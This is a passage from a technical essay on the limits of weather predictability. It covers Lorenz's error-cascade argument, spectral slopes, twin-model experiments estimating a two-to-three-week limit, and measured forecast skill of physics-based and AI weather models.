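$$T = \tau_0\,(1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + \dots) = \frac{\tau_0}{1-0.63} = 2.7\,\tau_0$$

The sum has infinitely many terms, but its value is finite whenever $p$ is less than 3. For $p = 3$ the factor is 1, so every step takes as long as the one before and the sum has no bound.

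As an illustration, suppose that the largest eddies are 5,000 km across and take 5 days to turn over.

| Size of the eddies where the error starts | Their turnover time if $p = 5/3$ | Time to reach the largest eddies if $p = 5/3$ | The same if $p = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 km | 5 days | 5.0 days | 5 days |
| 2,500 km | 3.1 days | 8.1 days | 10 days |
| 1,250 km | 2.0 days | 10.1 days | 15 days |
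| 156 km | 12 hours | 12.7 days | 30 days |
| 4.9 km | 1.2 hours | 13.4 days | 55 days |
| 5 m | 42 seconds | 13.5 days | 105 days |
| Arbitrarily small | Approaches zero | 13.5 days | No limit |

With $p = 5/3$, almost all of the available forecast time comes from the few largest eddy sizes. Improving an observing system so that it tracks every eddy down to 5 km instead of 10 km would add 1.2 hours. Going from 5 km to 5 m would add about two more hours and take a thousand times as many measurements in each horizontal direction. With $p = 3$, the same two improvements would add 5 days and 50 days, and a forecaster could predict the weather 60 days ahead by tracking eddies down to about 2.4 km.

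Palmer makes the same argument about the grid boxes of a weather model, using a simpler ratio of 2. If errors at each newly resolved scale grow twice as fast as those at the previous scale, a model that can forecast 7 days ahead gains 3.5 days when its grid boxes are halved in size and 1.75 more when they are halved again. Each further halving adds half as much as the one before, so the forecast range never exceeds 14 days.

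The argument also works in terms of the size of the error instead of the size of the eddy. For $p = 5/3$, the speed of an eddy varies as $k^{-1/3}$ and its turnover time as $k^{-2/3}$, which is the square of the speed. An error of amplitude $E$ has typically saturated the eddies whose speed is about $E$, and it grows at the pace of those eddies, so its growth rate is proportional to $1/E^2$. This gives

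$$\frac{dE}{dt} = \frac{c}{E}, \qquad T = \frac{E_{\text{tol}}^2 - E_0^2}{2c}$$

where $c$ is a constant and $E_{\text{tol}}$ is again the largest tolerable error. If the initial error is a tenth of the tolerable one, the horizon is already 99 per cent of the maximum. Reducing the initial error from a tenth to a millionth adds less than 1 per cent, or about three hours in the illustration. With a fixed doubling time of 2.4 days, the same reduction would add 40 days. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* derives its finite horizon from laws of this family, in which the growth rate rises as a power of $1/E$.

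The Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which infinitely small errors grow, is a poor guide to how far ahead the large-scale weather can be predicted. *Chaotic measures as an alternative to spectral measures for analysing turbulent flow* (2024) discusses Lorenz's theory alongside one by David Ruelle, in which the smallest eddies dominate this growth. A less viscous fluid has smaller and faster eddies, so its exponent is larger. But the paper also reports that the time for which the largest eddies can be predicted does not depend on the Reynolds number, which rises as viscosity falls. The large-scale weather can therefore be predictable for two weeks even if the atmosphere's Lyapunov exponent is enormous.

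### Lorenz's model and the bend in the spectrum

Lorenz did not rely on turnover times alone. He started from an equation for flow in two dimensions, the barotropic vorticity equation, and derived from it how the average energy of the errors evolves at each scale. He divided the motion into bands, each covering a factor of two in wavelength, down to a few tens of metres. With $Z$ as the list of error energies in the bands, the model is

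$$\frac{d^2 Z}{dt^2} = CZ$$

The matrix $C$ sets how strongly error in one band creates error in another, and it depends on the spectrum the user assumes. Once the error in a band saturates, the model holds it constant, and it continues to create error in the other bands. Lorenz assumed $p = 5/3$ and put a small error in the smallest scales. He found that cumulus clouds were predictable for about an hour, synoptic-scale weather for a few days and the largest scales for a few weeks. Saturation times shrank from one band to the next by the same factor as in the turnover-time argument.

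In 1985 Nastrom and Gage published measurements from commercial aircraft showing that the atmosphere's spectrum follows roughly $k^{-5/3}$ only at wavelengths below about 400 km. At larger scales it gradually steepens to roughly $k^{-3}$. Lorenz had therefore used the wrong slope for the highs and lows of the weather map. His model was also internally inconsistent, because two-dimensional flow of the kind his equation describes naturally produces a slope of −3. With that slope at all scales, the turnover times would add up to infinity and the argument for the limit would fail.

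Rotunno and Snyder (2008), in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, fixed the inconsistency by adapting the model to the surface quasigeostrophic equations, which describe large-scale flow driven by temperature differences along a boundary such as the ground. These equations are mathematically very similar to Lorenz's but do produce a slope of −5/3. Predictability was limited in the adapted model but unlimited in the original equation when it was used with its own slope of −3.

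This comparison changed both the equation and the slope. Durran and Gingrich (2014), in *Atmospheric Predictability*, ran the original equation with both slopes and the surface quasigeostrophic equation with a slope of −5/3. The slope affected the spread of errors more than the equation did. With a slope of −5/3, errors saturated at successively longer wavelengths in both equations, only slightly faster in the original one. With a slope of −3, errors did not spread in this way. Lorenz's choice of a two-dimensional equation was therefore less of a flaw than it seems.

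Even after the repair, the atmosphere has a slope of −3 at the scales that forecasters care about. The limit remains, because whether an infinite sum converges depends only on its tail, and the tail here consists of small eddies with a slope of −5/3. But the limit is longer. In the illustration, the turnover time would stay the same through the four halvings from 5,000 km to about 300 km and shrink only after that, so the total would be $4\tau_0 + 2.7\tau_0$, or $6.7\,\tau_0$. The limit would be about 34 days if the large eddies took 5 days to turn over, and 13 days if they took 2. It would reach 60 days only if they took 9.

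This sum is crude, because errors do not climb step by step through the −3 range. Durran and Gingrich cite work by Tribbia and Baumhefner in which small-scale errors mainly disturb the scales at which contrasts between warm and cold air feed growing storms, and the disturbances then grow rapidly on their own. This resembles Lorenz's picture from 1975. Whatever the forecaster does, small eddies cause an error of a certain size at the scales of the weather map within a day or so, and the large-scale weather then amplifies it over a couple of weeks.

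Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of the mesoscale range on error growth*, calculated the limit for the mixed spectrum. They ran Lorenz's model with 21 bands, a slope of −3 at large scales and −5/3 at small ones, and an initial error only in the smallest band. These are some of the times at which the bands became saturated:

| Wavelength | Predictability horizon |
|---|---|
| 20,000–40,000 km | 20.1 days |
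| 5,000–10,000 km | 12.6 days |
| 1,250–2,500 km | 8.7 days |
| 313–625 km | 5.3 days |
| 19.5–39.1 km | 1.2 days |
| 4.9–9.8 km | 10.8 hours |
| 610 m–1.2 km | 2.6 hours |
| 19–38 m | 41 minutes |

Even the longest of these times, for waves that reach around the globe, is only a third of 60 days. The error took only 2.6 hours to spread from eddies of about 20 m to eddies of about 1 km, so measuring everything down to 20 m instead of 1 km would extend the forecast by only about that long. These numbers come from a very simple model, and Leung and colleagues mention evidence that the mixed spectrum applies only to the upper troposphere in the middle latitudes.

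They also simulated the two-dimensional equation directly, with up to 2,048 wavenumbers in each direction. The large-scale range suppressed the fast growth of errors even at wavelengths well below the bend at 400 km. In the 21-band model, errors grew at the pace expected for a slope of −5/3 only at wavelengths below about 40 km. They concluded that a weather model needs a grid of a few kilometres to reproduce this rapid growth properly. Coarser models, including those that gave the doubling times of two to five days, miss most of it.

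*Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) studied two-dimensional flow without viscosity and concluded that interactions among many variables can make the large-scale motion more predictable, which it presented as the opposite of the picture Lorenz had made popular, in which more scales mean less predictability. However, the spectrum tends to be steep in two-dimensional flow, and Lorenz's own argument makes an exception for steep spectra. The result would count against a limit for the atmosphere only if the −5/3 range below 400 km did not exist.

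### How much depends on the 1969 model

In *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates*, Shen and colleagues (2024) question whether the two-week limit should be credited to the 1969 paper, and trace it to an earlier estimate from a 1960s model. They also re-examine the mechanism usually cited for the limit, in which eddies smaller than 38 m add almost nothing to the total.

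The turnover-time argument calls for caution because it rests on dimensional analysis, which shows how times change with scale but leaves out a constant factor. If an error needs two turnover times to move up one step, the 13.5 days in the illustration become 27, and if it needs 4.4, they become about 60. The sum would still be finite, but it cannot by itself show that the limit is shorter than two months.

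Lorenz's model supplies the missing constant, but it relies on assumptions of its own. Its equations are linear, so Lorenz had to impose saturation separately. It also uses a simplified treatment of turbulence that sometimes produces negative error energies, which are physically impossible. Leung and colleagues regard this as a minor defect that only delays the growth of the errors. Durran and Gingrich replaced the abrupt cut-off at saturation with a gradual levelling-off, which slowed the growth near saturation but changed little else.

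Better evidence that the limit is finite comes from more advanced turbulence models that do not share these defects. Durran and Gingrich cite those of Leith (1971), Leith and Kraichnan (1972), and Métais and Lesieur (1986), which all gave finite limits for a slope of −5/3. Estimating the limit in days requires models of the actual weather.

### Are butterflies to blame?

In 1972, Lorenz blamed the forecast errors of the time mainly on poor observations of the coarse pattern, incomplete knowledge of the physics and approximations in the models, rather than on the inability to observe small eddies.

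Durran and Gingrich revived a forgotten experiment from Lorenz's 1969 paper. In his well-known experiment A, Lorenz put the initial error in very small eddies. In experiment B, he put an error with the same absolute energy in the largest eddies. Forecasts failed just as quickly in both. An error at large scales spreads very fast to small ones, saturates them and then spreads back up, much as if it had started in the small ones.

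Small eddies have little energy, so an error that is total for them would be tiny for large ones. With a slope of −5/3, an error of 100 per cent in the energy at a wavelength of 10 km is equal to an error of

$$\left(\frac{10\ \text{km}}{400\ \text{km}}\right)^{5/3} \approx 0.2\ \text{per cent}$$

in the energy at 400 km. (Durran and Gingrich apply the 0.2 per cent to wind speeds as well. Since energy varies as the square of speed, the corresponding error in wind speed is nearer 5 per cent.) They then imagine butterflies all over the world flapping in coordination, so that the error at a wavelength of 10 cm is total. An error of a billionth of one per cent in the energy at 400 km would do as much damage.

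Durran and Gingrich checked how realistic this was against 100-member ensemble forecasts of two winter storms on the East Coast of the United States, made with a weather model on a 5 km grid. The initial errors in these ensembles were largest at the largest scales, and they grew there from the first hours without needing errors to spread up from smaller scales. A modified version of Lorenz's model reproduced this growth surprisingly well. Removing all initial errors at wavelengths below 400 km from that model hardly changed the errors from hour 6 onwards. When the initial errors above 400 km were removed instead, the error at a wavelength of 100 km took about three times as long to reach a third of its maximum.

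The subtitle of their paper, "Why Butterflies Are Not of Practical Importance", seems right about today's forecasts, but it does not remove the limit on prediction. A forecaster who measured either the small eddies or the large ones perfectly would still fail because of tiny errors in the others. Lorenz concluded from his experiments that when the initial error is small enough, its scale hardly matters. Leung and colleagues found the same for the mixed spectrum. A forecast for day 60 would therefore require near-perfect knowledge of every scale.

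### What mathematicians have and have not proved

All of this evidence comes from simplified models and scaling arguments. Mathematicians have proved a result for one relevant case, and it seems at first to contradict Lorenz.

The Navier–Stokes equations are the standard equations for the flow of a viscous fluid. In two dimensions, they have a unique solution that depends continuously on the starting state, as Olga Ladyzhenskaya first showed. If $w(t)$ is the difference between two solutions at time $t$, $\nu$ is the viscosity and $M$ is a constant, then

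$$\|w(t)\| \le L\,\|w(0)\|, \qquad L = \exp\left(\frac{M}{2\nu}\int_0^t \|\nabla u\|^2\,ds\right)$$

Here $\|\nabla u\|$ measures how sharply the wind varies from place to place in one of the two solutions. For any lead time $t$, including 60 days, $L$ is finite, so a small enough initial error keeps the final error below any chosen tolerance. Two-dimensional viscous flow therefore has no finite-time limit on prediction in the strict sense, whatever its spectrum.

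Leung and colleagues explain why this is of little help to forecasters. The value of $L$ depends on the model's resolution, because $\|\nabla u\|^2$ is the sum of $k^2E(k)$ over all wavenumbers. If $p$ is less than 3, this sum keeps increasing as the model includes smaller eddies, and $L$ increases exponentially with it. Moving the initial error to smaller eddies reduces it only as a power of their size, so the error bound gets worse with every improvement in resolution. This continues until the model includes eddies so small that viscosity smooths them out, which would require a resolution at least ten million times finer than that of weather models. Leung and colleagues therefore call the flow's predictability "practically" finite, even though the flow is indefinitely predictable in theory.

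If $p$ is greater than 3, the limit on prediction disappears. The borderline case of $p = 3$, a slope of −3, is unsettled. Lorenz extrapolated from shallower slopes and expected no limit. When Leung and colleagues ran his model with a slope of −3, the time errors took to spread from one scale to the next still became slightly shorter towards small scales, and the effect was stronger in five pairs of direct simulations. They therefore inferred a finite limit, but could not explain the disagreement with Lorenz. The borderline case matters little for the weather, because the atmosphere's slope at small scales is −5/3.

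The atmosphere is three-dimensional, which makes the mathematics harder. *The real butterfly effect* (Palmer, Döring and Seregin, 2014) describes it as an open question whether the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations have a finite-time limit on prediction. The question is related to the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize problem of whether these equations always have smooth solutions. If they do, solutions depend continuously on the starting state, as in two dimensions, and Lorenz's limit does not strictly hold for a viscous fluid.

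Palmer, Döring and Seregin argue that the effect is real in a weaker, asymptotic sense. It holds for errors that are small compared with the weather but still large compared with the eddies that viscosity smooths out. They add that the effect is intermittent, with small-scale errors limiting the forecast more severely on some occasions than on others, and that forecasters can use ensembles to tell in advance which to expect.

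As the illustration shows, a forecaster would gain little if the strict limit turned out to be false. Suppose viscosity becomes dominant in eddies about 1 mm across. By the scaling for $p = 5/3$, these turn over in about 0.15 seconds. Errors smaller than these eddies would grow like those in an ordinary chaotic system, with a fixed doubling time, so each further halving of the initial error would extend the forecast by roughly 0.15 seconds. Reaching 60 days instead of 13.5 would take about 27 million halvings, which means measuring every cubic millimetre of air to about eight million more decimal places. Random molecular motion would make all but the first few of those digits meaningless.

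## How long the limit is, measured in weather models

Meteorologists estimate the limit in days with identical-twin experiments. They run one weather model twice from nearly identical starting conditions, treat one run as the real weather and the other as the forecast, and measure how the difference grows. Both runs follow the same equations, so faults in the model do not add a separate error. The time the difference takes to saturate is an estimate of how long a forecast would last with a perfect model. The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the model reproduces the growth of errors in the real atmosphere.

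### Where the two-week figure came from

Lorenz (1965), in *A study of the predictability of a 28-variable atmospheric model*, made the first systematic measurement. His model treated the atmosphere as two layers of air carrying waves of three different lengths. He computed 64 days of weather and, at the start of each two-day stretch, changed each of the 28 variables in turn by a small amount to see what the change would become. The 28 outcomes together determine the fate of any small error. All errors of one size form a sphere in a space of 28 dimensions, and the model's weather stretches this sphere into an ellipsoid. If $\lambda_i$ is the factor by which the $i$-th axis changes, the root-mean-square growth of a random error is

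$$\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{i=1}^{28}\lambda_i^2}$$

In the four days after day 48, the longest axis grew 126-fold and the next longest only 2.5-fold, so a random error typically grew about 24-fold.

That was an extreme case. Small errors doubled in about four days on average, but they shrank in four of the 32 two-day periods. They grew less than threefold over one eight-day period and more than fortyfold over another. Lorenz judged that a global forecast became unacceptable once its errors had grown fivefold. By that standard, some forecasts would have stayed acceptable for two weeks and others for only three days, and he saw little prospect of forecasting the weather at a particular moment a month ahead. He also noted that the model's temperature contrast between equator and pole was about twice as large as it should be, which made its weather develop too fast. Correcting for this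 would put the limit between about a week and a month.

This model is too simple to test premise 4. Lorenz started six runs with differences so tiny that the runs stayed close for about 48 days. Even smaller differences would have kept them close for longer, because the model has no thunderstorms or other small features whose errors could shorten that time.

In 1966 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by Charney, reported on similar experiments with three much larger models: one from Leith, one from Joseph Smagorinsky, and one from Yale Mintz and Akio Arakawa at the University of California, Los Angeles. The panel estimated a doubling time of five days and a limit of "about two weeks in the winter and somewhat longer in the summer". Shen, Pielke and colleagues (2024) trace the two-week figure to this report in *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*. They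 say the five-day doubling time came from the Mintz–Arakawa model and the panel extrapolated the two-week limit from it.

Errors that double every five days grow sevenfold in two weeks. An initial temperature error of 1 °C would become 7 °C, roughly the saturation level in the earlier example of a town. An initial error of 0.5 °C would take 19 days to reach that level. A five-day doubling time therefore gives a two-week limit only if the initial error is about a seventh of the saturation level.

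The panel's experiments did not agree on two weeks either. In one set that Shen and colleagues quote, the Northern Hemisphere lost all predictability after 19 days when the initial error was random, after 26 days when it was wave-shaped, and after 29 days when it was confined to one area. In Smagorinsky's model, the flow was almost periodic and errors grew slowly for the first month, but later the errors doubled in six or seven days. The panel thought that the first month did not resemble the real atmosphere very well.

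Smagorinsky's next model had nine levels and included moisture. In 1969 he reported that its smallest errors doubled in three days, yet he concluded that the limit for synoptic-scale weather was at least three weeks. The limit can be longer even though errors grow faster if the initial errors are small enough, since errors that double every three days grow by a factor of 128 in three weeks. Lorenz's estimate at the time was "perhaps three weeks", and he was reluctant to name a maximum without a safety factor.

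Shen and colleagues call the two-week limit a hypothesis and compare it to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They consider the limit a reasonable extrapolation from 1960s models rather than a law of fundamental physics, and they think forecasts beyond two weeks may be possible. Their account of how the number arose is fair, but it does not settle whether the number is right, because later experiments used much better models and much smaller errors.

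### Lorenz's two bounds

By 1982, ECMWF was producing a ten-day forecast every day, and Lorenz saw that it had already done most of the computing for a twin experiment. Monday's forecast for Tuesday and the analysis for Tuesday are two slightly different estimates of the same atmospheric state. Monday's forecast runs on past Tuesday, and the centre also starts a new forecast from Tuesday's analysis. The difference between the two forecasts on later days shows how quickly the model amplifies a small error.

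He used the 100 days from 1 December 1980 to 10 March 1981 and measured two kinds of difference in the height of the 500 hPa surface:

- The difference between forecasts and the later analyses is the actual forecast error. It gives a lower bound on predictability, because forecasters have already achieved this much.
- The difference between two forecasts for the same day shows how errors would grow if the model were perfect. It gives an upper bound, provided that errors in the model grow at the same rate as errors in the atmosphere.

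The actual errors grew about twice as fast as differences of the same size between forecasts, so the model had a lot of room for improvement. Part of the gap came from simple biases. When Lorenz corrected the average and the variability of the forecasts and looked only at the Northern Hemisphere, where observations were denser, the actual errors grew only about a third faster. From this comparison, he estimated that an error takes between seven and ten days to grow from one seventh to six sevenths of its saturation value.

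Lorenz concluded that ten-day forecasts could eventually become as good as the seven-day forecasts of 1982, even if one-day forecasts did not improve. Halving the one-day error would add another two days. He thought skilful forecasts of the weather at a particular moment a month or more ahead were still impossible.

The useful range of forecasts has since grown from seven days to about ten, as Lorenz expected. Better models, observations and data assimilation all contributed, whereas his calculation had kept the one-day error fixed.

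He also described a pessimistic possibility, that more realistic models would show errors growing faster, which would lower the upper bound. That has happened too. Judt (2018), in *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations*, reports that estimates of the doubling time fell steadily as models improved, then settled at 1.2 to 1.7 days.

| Study | Model | Doubling time |
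|---|---|---|
| Lorenz, 1965 | 28 variables | About 4 days |
| Charney's panel, 1966 | Early global circulation models | 5 days |
| Smagorinsky, 1969 | Nine levels, with moisture | 3 days |
| Lorenz, 1982 | ECMWF, whole globe | 2.4 days |
| Lorenz, 1982 | The same, with biases corrected | 2.2 days |
| Lorenz, 1982 | The same, Northern Hemisphere winter only | 1.9 days |
| Studies from 1995 to 2004, collected by Judt | Global models | 1.2 to 1.7 days |
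| Judt, 2018 | 4 km grid, days 3 to 10 | 1.8 days |

These doubling times are for the amplitude of the error, except possibly the range of 1.2 to 1.7 days, which Judt does not specify as amplitude or variance. If the amplitude doubles every 1.5 days, it doubles 40 times by day 60 and grows about a trillionfold. Forecasts have improved despite the shorter doubling times because they now start from smaller errors and use better models.

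### Nearly perfect starts in the best models

Zhang and colleagues tested how much forecasts would improve if the initial state of the atmosphere were known almost perfectly. They used two of the highest-resolution global models available in 2019, which capture more of the rapid error growth at small scales.

They ran ECMWF's 9 km model for 20 days from each of six dates, 24–26 December 2015 and 24–26 June 2016. The winter period included a cold spell in northern Europe, and the summer period included severe floods in China. For each date they made two ensembles of ten members. In the first, the members' starting states differed by as much as the estimated error in ECMWF's analysis. In the second, they cut these differences to 10 per cent of their original size, which reduced their energy to 1 per cent. They thought that no future analysis would probably ever be this accurate.

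With present-day errors, the ensembles saturated after about 10 to 12 days, and the anomaly correlation fell to 0.6 after about 10 days. With errors a tenth as large, the ensembles saturated after 14 to 15 days, and the correlation fell to 0.6 after 13 to 15 days. The results were similar in both seasons and both hemispheres.

The forecasts for 8 January 2016 are an example of saturation. Northern Europe was unusually cold that day, and temperatures in the United States were near or a little above normal. A 15-day forecast from the best available analysis missed the cold in Europe. Another run, which differed from it at the start by only a tenth of the usual error, predicted that northern Europe would be slightly warmer than normal and most of the United States extremely cold. Such forecasts were almost indistinguishable from random samples of the climate for that date.

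Smaller features became unpredictable sooner. Even with the reduced initial errors, wind errors saturated in less than 3 days at scales below 200 km, in less than 5 days below 400 km and in less than 10 days below 1,000 km. The errors first appeared where it was raining, travelled with the developing storms and had spread throughout the middle latitudes after three days.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated the gains from smaller improvements. Reducing the initial error by 20 per cent would extend forecasts by about a day, halving it would extend them by two days, and reducing it by 90 per cent would extend them by three to five. If every halving gained two days, as the first does, a 90 per cent reduction (about 3.3 halvings) would gain between six and seven days. The estimated gain is smaller, as expected from premise 4, although the estimates are rough.

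The second model, from the United States, had a 3 km grid and needed so much computing that Zhang and colleagues could do only one pair of ten-day runs. The difference between the two runs grew about as fast as in ECMWF's model and stayed within the range of that model's ten members. Ten days is too short to show when the error would saturate, but the agreement makes it less likely that the early growth was peculiar to one model.

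### What the fitted equation assumes

To extrapolate to even smaller errors, Zhang and colleagues fitted an equation to the growth of the error:

$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt} = (a\varepsilon + b)(1-\varepsilon)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the variance of the error divided by its saturation value, so it runs from 0 to 1. The constant $a$ is the growth rate of errors in the large-scale weather, and $b$ represents the errors that small-scale processes such as thunderstorms keep adding to the larger scales. In the fits, $a$ was larger in winter, when contrasts between warm and cold air are stronger, and $b$ was larger in summer, when there is more convection.

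Separating the variables and integrating gives the time for the error to grow from $\varepsilon_0$ to a threshold $\varepsilon_*$:

$$T = \frac{1}{a+b}\,\ln\frac{(a\varepsilon_*+b)(1-\varepsilon_0)}{(a\varepsilon_0+b)(1-\varepsilon_*)}$$

Setting $\varepsilon_0 = 0$ gives the longest possible horizon:

$$T_{\max} = \frac{1}{a+b}\,\ln\frac{a\varepsilon_*+b}{b\,(1-\varepsilon_*)}$$

This horizon is finite whenever $b$ is above zero. With illustrative values of $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.01$ per day, an error that starts at zero reaches 95 per cent of saturation after 13.5 days. If $b$ is zero, the horizon grows without limit as the initial error shrinks.

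Those values understate how much a better start would help, because they put the horizon for present-day errors at 12.7 days, less than a day short of the maximum. Values of $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.0005$ come closer to the saturation times in the experiment:

| Initial error, as a share of the saturated amplitude | Horizon with $b = 0.0005$ | Horizon with $b = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent (roughly today's) | 10.7 days | 10.8 days |
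| 1 per cent | 14.4 days | 17.4 days |
| 0.1 per cent | 14.5 days | 23.9 days |
| 0.001 per cent | 14.5 days | 37.1 days |
| None | 14.5 days | No limit |

Once the error is down to 1 per cent of saturation, eliminating the rest extends the forecast by only four or five hours. Zhang and colleagues reached the same conclusion from their own fit, finding that further improvements might add only hours or even minutes.

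This extrapolation assumes that small-scale processes would keep adding error at the rate $b$ even as the initial error approached zero, which is the question premise 4 is about. The smallest errors in the experiment were around 1 per cent of saturation. The equation applies the same $b$ to all smaller errors, so it necessarily gives a finite limit. It must be wrong at zero error, since two runs of a deterministic model from identical starts never separate.

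But the exact value of $b$ matters little for a forecast two months ahead. The maximum forecast range depends on $b$ only through its logarithm, so $b$ would have to be about 65 trillion times smaller to give a maximum of 60 days. Alternatively, $a$ would have to be about five times smaller, so that large-scale errors took almost ten days to double in amplitude. If $b$ were zero, a 60-day forecast would be possible in principle, but it would need an initial error no larger than about three billionths of the saturated amplitude, or 0.00000002 °C in the example town.

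### Žagar and Szunyogh's objections

The meteorologists Nedjeljka Žagar and Istvan Szunyogh published a critical comment on this experiment in 2020. Sun, Zhang and colleagues answered three main objections in *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020).

Žagar and Szunyogh doubted that the ensembles represented real forecast uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues had left out two things that ECMWF's operational ensemble includes, disturbances chosen to grow quickly and random changes that represent model error. Sun and colleagues replied that adding them would have defeated the experiment's purpose, which was to show how errors grow in a perfect model. They also examined ECMWF's operational forecasts for the same summer dates. Errors in those forecasts grew faster at first, but after two days the growth rates were almost the same. Using ten ensemble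 members instead of 50 made practically no difference.

The next objection concerned the reduction of errors to 10 per cent. Analysis errors are largest in the tropics and at large scales, so dividing all errors by ten removes the most error there in absolute terms. Žagar and Szunyogh suspected that this explained much of the gain in the middle latitudes. Sun and colleagues called this speculative and pointed to experiments in which very small errors grew in much the same way whatever their initial scale. That is a good defence of the ultimate limit, but a less convincing explanation of where the extra three to five days come from, which matters to anyone deciding what to observe better.

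Žagar and Szunyogh also preferred a different equation for error growth, which they fitted separately to each horizontal scale. Sun and colleagues showed that the two equations are equivalent once the constants are renamed. They objected to fitting each scale separately because errors at one scale quickly spread to the others. The two groups also interpret the constants differently. In real forecasts, a faulty model adds error continuously, just as the $b$ term does, so a fit to such forecasts cannot separate model faults from the effects of small-scale weather. The twin experiment avoids this problem because both runs use the same model.

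In their reply, Sun and colleagues made explicit that extending real forecasts by up to five days will require better models as well as better initial conditions. They also cautioned against reading too much into fitted equations, since many factors can affect the constants.

### Starting from much smaller errors

Two other groups tested smaller errors directly. Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022) took 12 weather situations from October 2016 to September 2017 and ran a global model with a 40 km grid for 31 days. They reduced the estimated errors of the analysis to 50, 20, 10 and 0.1 per cent of their original size. They found a potential gain of four to five days over forecasts with present-day errors. Reducing the errors to 10 per cent achieved nearly all of this gain, and the further hundredfold reduction added little.

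The reason is that different processes limit the forecast as the initial errors shrink. Errors of today's size grow mainly in the large-scale weather, and thunderstorms hardly matter on average. Selz and colleagues found that when the initial errors are very small, the heat released as clouds form makes them grow very rapidly at small scales and then spread to larger scales. These results agree with Durran and Gingrich's conclusion that butterflies are unimportant for today's forecasts.

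A 40 km grid is too coarse to represent individual thunderstorms, so the model used a scheme that represents them with random numbers, which differed between runs. Even runs with identical starting conditions would therefore diverge, so the scheme itself caused part of the limit. When Selz and colleagues repeated the experiment with a scheme that used no random numbers, the limit was 5 to 10 per cent longer, or about a day in two weeks, and only when the initial errors were small.

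Judt avoided most of this difficulty by using a 4 km grid, which is fine enough for the model to simulate large thunderstorms directly. The grid had almost 37 million cells in each of its 55 layers. He ran a control simulation of the weather from 20 October to 9 November 2012, then three more runs of 20, 15 and 10 days. These three started from the control run's state with random temperature errors of about 0.01 °C added at every point, far smaller than any observational error.

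For the first two days, the errors grew mainly in thunderstorms and along fronts. Their energy, which is a variance, at first doubled in less than an hour and grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 by the end of this phase. Between about day 2 and day 13, the errors grew with the large-scale highs and lows, and their energy took 1.6 days to double. At that rate, the growth of the first two days would have taken 16 to 21 days. A forecaster who knew every scale almost perfectly would therefore lose most of that advantage within two days. Judt estimated that such a forecaster would gain at most two days over one who knew the synoptic-scale weather perfectly but nothing about smaller features.

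The error in the lower atmosphere, where weather happens, saturated on day 17. Only one pair of runs lasted long enough to show this, so Judt gave the limit as a range of two to three weeks. He concluded that predicting the weather more than a month ahead is most likely impossible, even with better future technology. His saturation level came from data with a coarser grid of about 80 km, which leaves out some natural small-scale variability, so the true limit may be a little longer.

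The limit also depends on altitude and latitude. In the stratosphere, the error had not saturated after 20 days. In a later paper, *Atmospheric predictability of the tropics, middle latitudes, and polar regions*, Judt (2020) separated the globe by latitude and found a limit of about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics. The tropical figure is a minimum, so this experiment does not by itself rule out a 60-day forecast for a tropical town. Judt concluded that present forecasts are still well short of the limit, especially in the tropics, and that better models could help there.

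Global averages can also hide individual features that stay predictable. On day 7.5, a typhoon in the South China Sea was in almost the same place and looked very similar in Judt's control and disturbed runs, even though errors at the scale of such storms were close to saturation by then. Scores that compare winds point by point can miss this predictability. No typhoon lasts long enough for this to help with a forecast for day 60.

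### How much depends on the models

All these experiments measure error growth in a model, so a fault that the models share would affect every estimate. The models differ in their numerical methods, grids and treatment of clouds, yet all give limits of about two to three weeks for the middle latitudes. But none resolves small clouds. Sun and colleagues accept that the estimate might change once global grids become finer than about 1 km and moist convection is fully resolved.

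Finer grids would probably shorten the estimated limit. Zhang and colleagues note that better models generally resolve more small-scale instabilities, which make errors grow faster, so their own estimate may be too long. They also allow that including more of the small scales could raise the upper bound. Real forecasts cannot settle this, because their errors come from both the atmosphere's instability and the model's faults. If forecasts fail after ten days, we know only that the limit is at least ten days.

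In another of his 1969 papers, Lorenz tried to measure error growth without using a model. He searched weather records for analogues, pairs of past dates with similar weather, and measured how quickly the weather diverged afterwards. He estimated that small errors double in less than three days. Shen and colleagues explain that the records were too short to contain any very close pairs, so Lorenz had to extrapolate from large differences to small ones. To do this, he assumed the same quadratic levelling-off that he later applied to ECMWF's forecasts. The analogues are therefore good evidence that large errors grow in the real atmosphere roughly as they do in models, but they provide no direct evidence about the very small errors on which a finite-time limit depends.

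## How the skill of real forecasts falls with lead time

Forecasting centres compare their forecasts with the weather that follows, so the loss of skill with lead time has been measured as well as predicted by theory. The measured loss reflects faults in models and observations as well as chaos, so the records show the minimum skill that is possible. They also show how far today's best forecasts are from predicting the weather on day 60.

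### The curve for the large-scale weather

*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) scored ten AI weather models on forecasts from 30 dates across all four seasons. The average error in the height of the 500 hPa surface was about 30 m on day 5 and between 65 and 89 m on day 10, depending on the model.

These errors can be turned into approximate correlations. If forecasts vary as much as real weather, the error variance is $2\sigma^2(1-r)$ and the saturated variance is $2\sigma^2$, so

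$$r = 1 - \left(\frac{E}{E_\infty}\right)^2$$

Lorenz's 1982 fit put the saturation error $E_\infty$ at about 110 m. With that value, an error of 30 m corresponds to a correlation of 0.93, and an error of 77 m, the middle of the range for day 10, corresponds to 0.51. The values for the other days come from Lorenz's growth equation, drawn through these two points.

The same curve can be shifted to describe more accurate models. In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, the scores of the three best models (FengWu, FuXi and ECMWF's AIFS) stayed above 0.6 until about day 10. In *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025) put the advantage of AI models over ECMWF's physics-based model at about a third of a day.

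| Lead time | Typical AI model | Best AI models | ECMWF's physics-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 3 days | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 5 days | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 7 days | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 10 days | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
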